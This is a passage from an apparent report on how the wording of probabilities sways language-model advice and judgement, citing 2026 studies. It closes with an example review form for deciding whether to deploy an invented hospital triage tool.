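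*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *FramingQA* (2026) found that, in law, medicine and finance, openly available models with moderate average accuracy could be almost entirely inconsistent when the framing changed, so a single accuracy score would not reveal the inconsistency.

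In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a reviewer's job. They asked seven models for advice in 240 situations, such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment, and each model could answer yes, no or uncertain. Replacing a chance of success with the equivalent chance of not succeeding, such as "60% chance of success" with "40% chance of not succeeding", changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Direct switches between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change, in 1,301 of 6,644 cases, was from uncertain with the positive wording to no with the negative. In another 681, the answer went from yes to uncertain.

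How much this matters to an organisation depends on its burden of proof. If the rule is "deploy unless shown dangerous", an uncertain answer leads to deployment and a no does not, so at least 20% of decisions would change with the wording. If the rule is "withhold unless shown safe", an uncertain answer leads to refusal, as a no does, so changes from yes to uncertain would matter and at least 10% of decisions would change.

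Wording may have less influence on models trained to reason through problems. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Framing hardly affected the reasoning models, while conversational models were more sensitive to it than the people were. The researchers traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that framing hardly affected, changed its advice in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases. A model can calculate an answer to a gamble with stated payoffs, but whether someone should have a risky treatment, or a hospital should accept more false alarms to find one more cancer, also depends on what people value.

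Wording can also affect a model's judgement without changing its choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a model that, instead of writing text, returns a choice and probabilities for software to use. In a version of the classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option every time after the gain wording and 97% of the time after the loss wording. Yet the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the risky option by 34 points on average. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always chose the certain option, but the loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by 11 points.

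Suppose a company's automated review uses those probabilities, accepting Jev's choice if its probability is at least 80% and otherwise sending the case to a person. In the original problem, Jev gave the certain option a probability of about 95% after the gain wording and about 60% after the loss wording. The software would accept the first choice and send the second case to a person, although the facts and the chosen answer were the same. A company that checked only the final choices would think framing had almost no effect on the model.

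Organisations can reduce the influence of wording by changing what a model reads. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models both probabilities in a standard form, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a model was asked an identical question again. Telling the models to ignore the wording reduced the share only to 22.8%. The standard form works largely by making the two requests almost identical, so the advice becomes consistent but not necessarily good.

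Models have one advantage over human reviewers, who would remember the first version of a case when shown the second. An organisation can give a model the accuracy version and the error version in separate conversations, several times each, and send the case to a person whenever the answers differ. None of these experiments included the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may be more consistent, but an organisation can run this check on any model before relying on it.

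### A one-page review form

The example form below is filled in for the invented triage tool and its trial with 10,000 patients. Experiments support the use of counts and lists of reasons, and the split reading order is based on the experiments on mixed groups. The fixed limit and the outside check rest more on reasoning and past failures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Deploy everywhere, deploy in one department, extend the trial, or withhold |
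| Alternatives to the tool | Nurses alone, or one more nurse |
| Result for 200 emergencies | Nurses alone: 170 recognised, 30 missed. With the tool: 172 recognised, 28 missed |
| Cases that changed | 12 recognised only with the tool, 10 missed only with the tool |
| Range the trial allows | From 11 fewer to 7 more missed emergencies per 10,000 patients |
| Other results | Average wait for other patients: 90 minutes without the tool, 70 with it |
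| Limit | The range must exclude more than 5 extra missed emergencies per 10,000 patients. The hospital set this limit before the trial, and any change applies only to later systems |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | No use outside the trial |
| Outside check | A statistician from another department recalculated the results from patient records before reading the proposal |
| Harm from deploying | Nurses may trust a wrong rating and miss an emergency they would have recognised |
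| Harm from withholding | Patients wait longer, including those whose emergencies the nurses have missed |
| Reading order | Half of the reviewers read the safety results first, and half the waiting times |
| Before discussion | Each reviewer records a decision and the reasons for it, and expects to explain them to the hospital's safety director, who has not stated a view |
| Decision | Extend the trial, because 7 is above the limit of 5 |

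If the next 10,000 patients produced the same results, the range would narrow to between about 8.5 fewer and 4.5 more missed emergencies per 10,000, and the tool would pass. The hospital would then know that any increase is probably within the limit it had set, and could decide whether shorter waits are worth that risk. It would still not know whether the tool prevents missed emergencies, which would take about 430,000 patients to establish.
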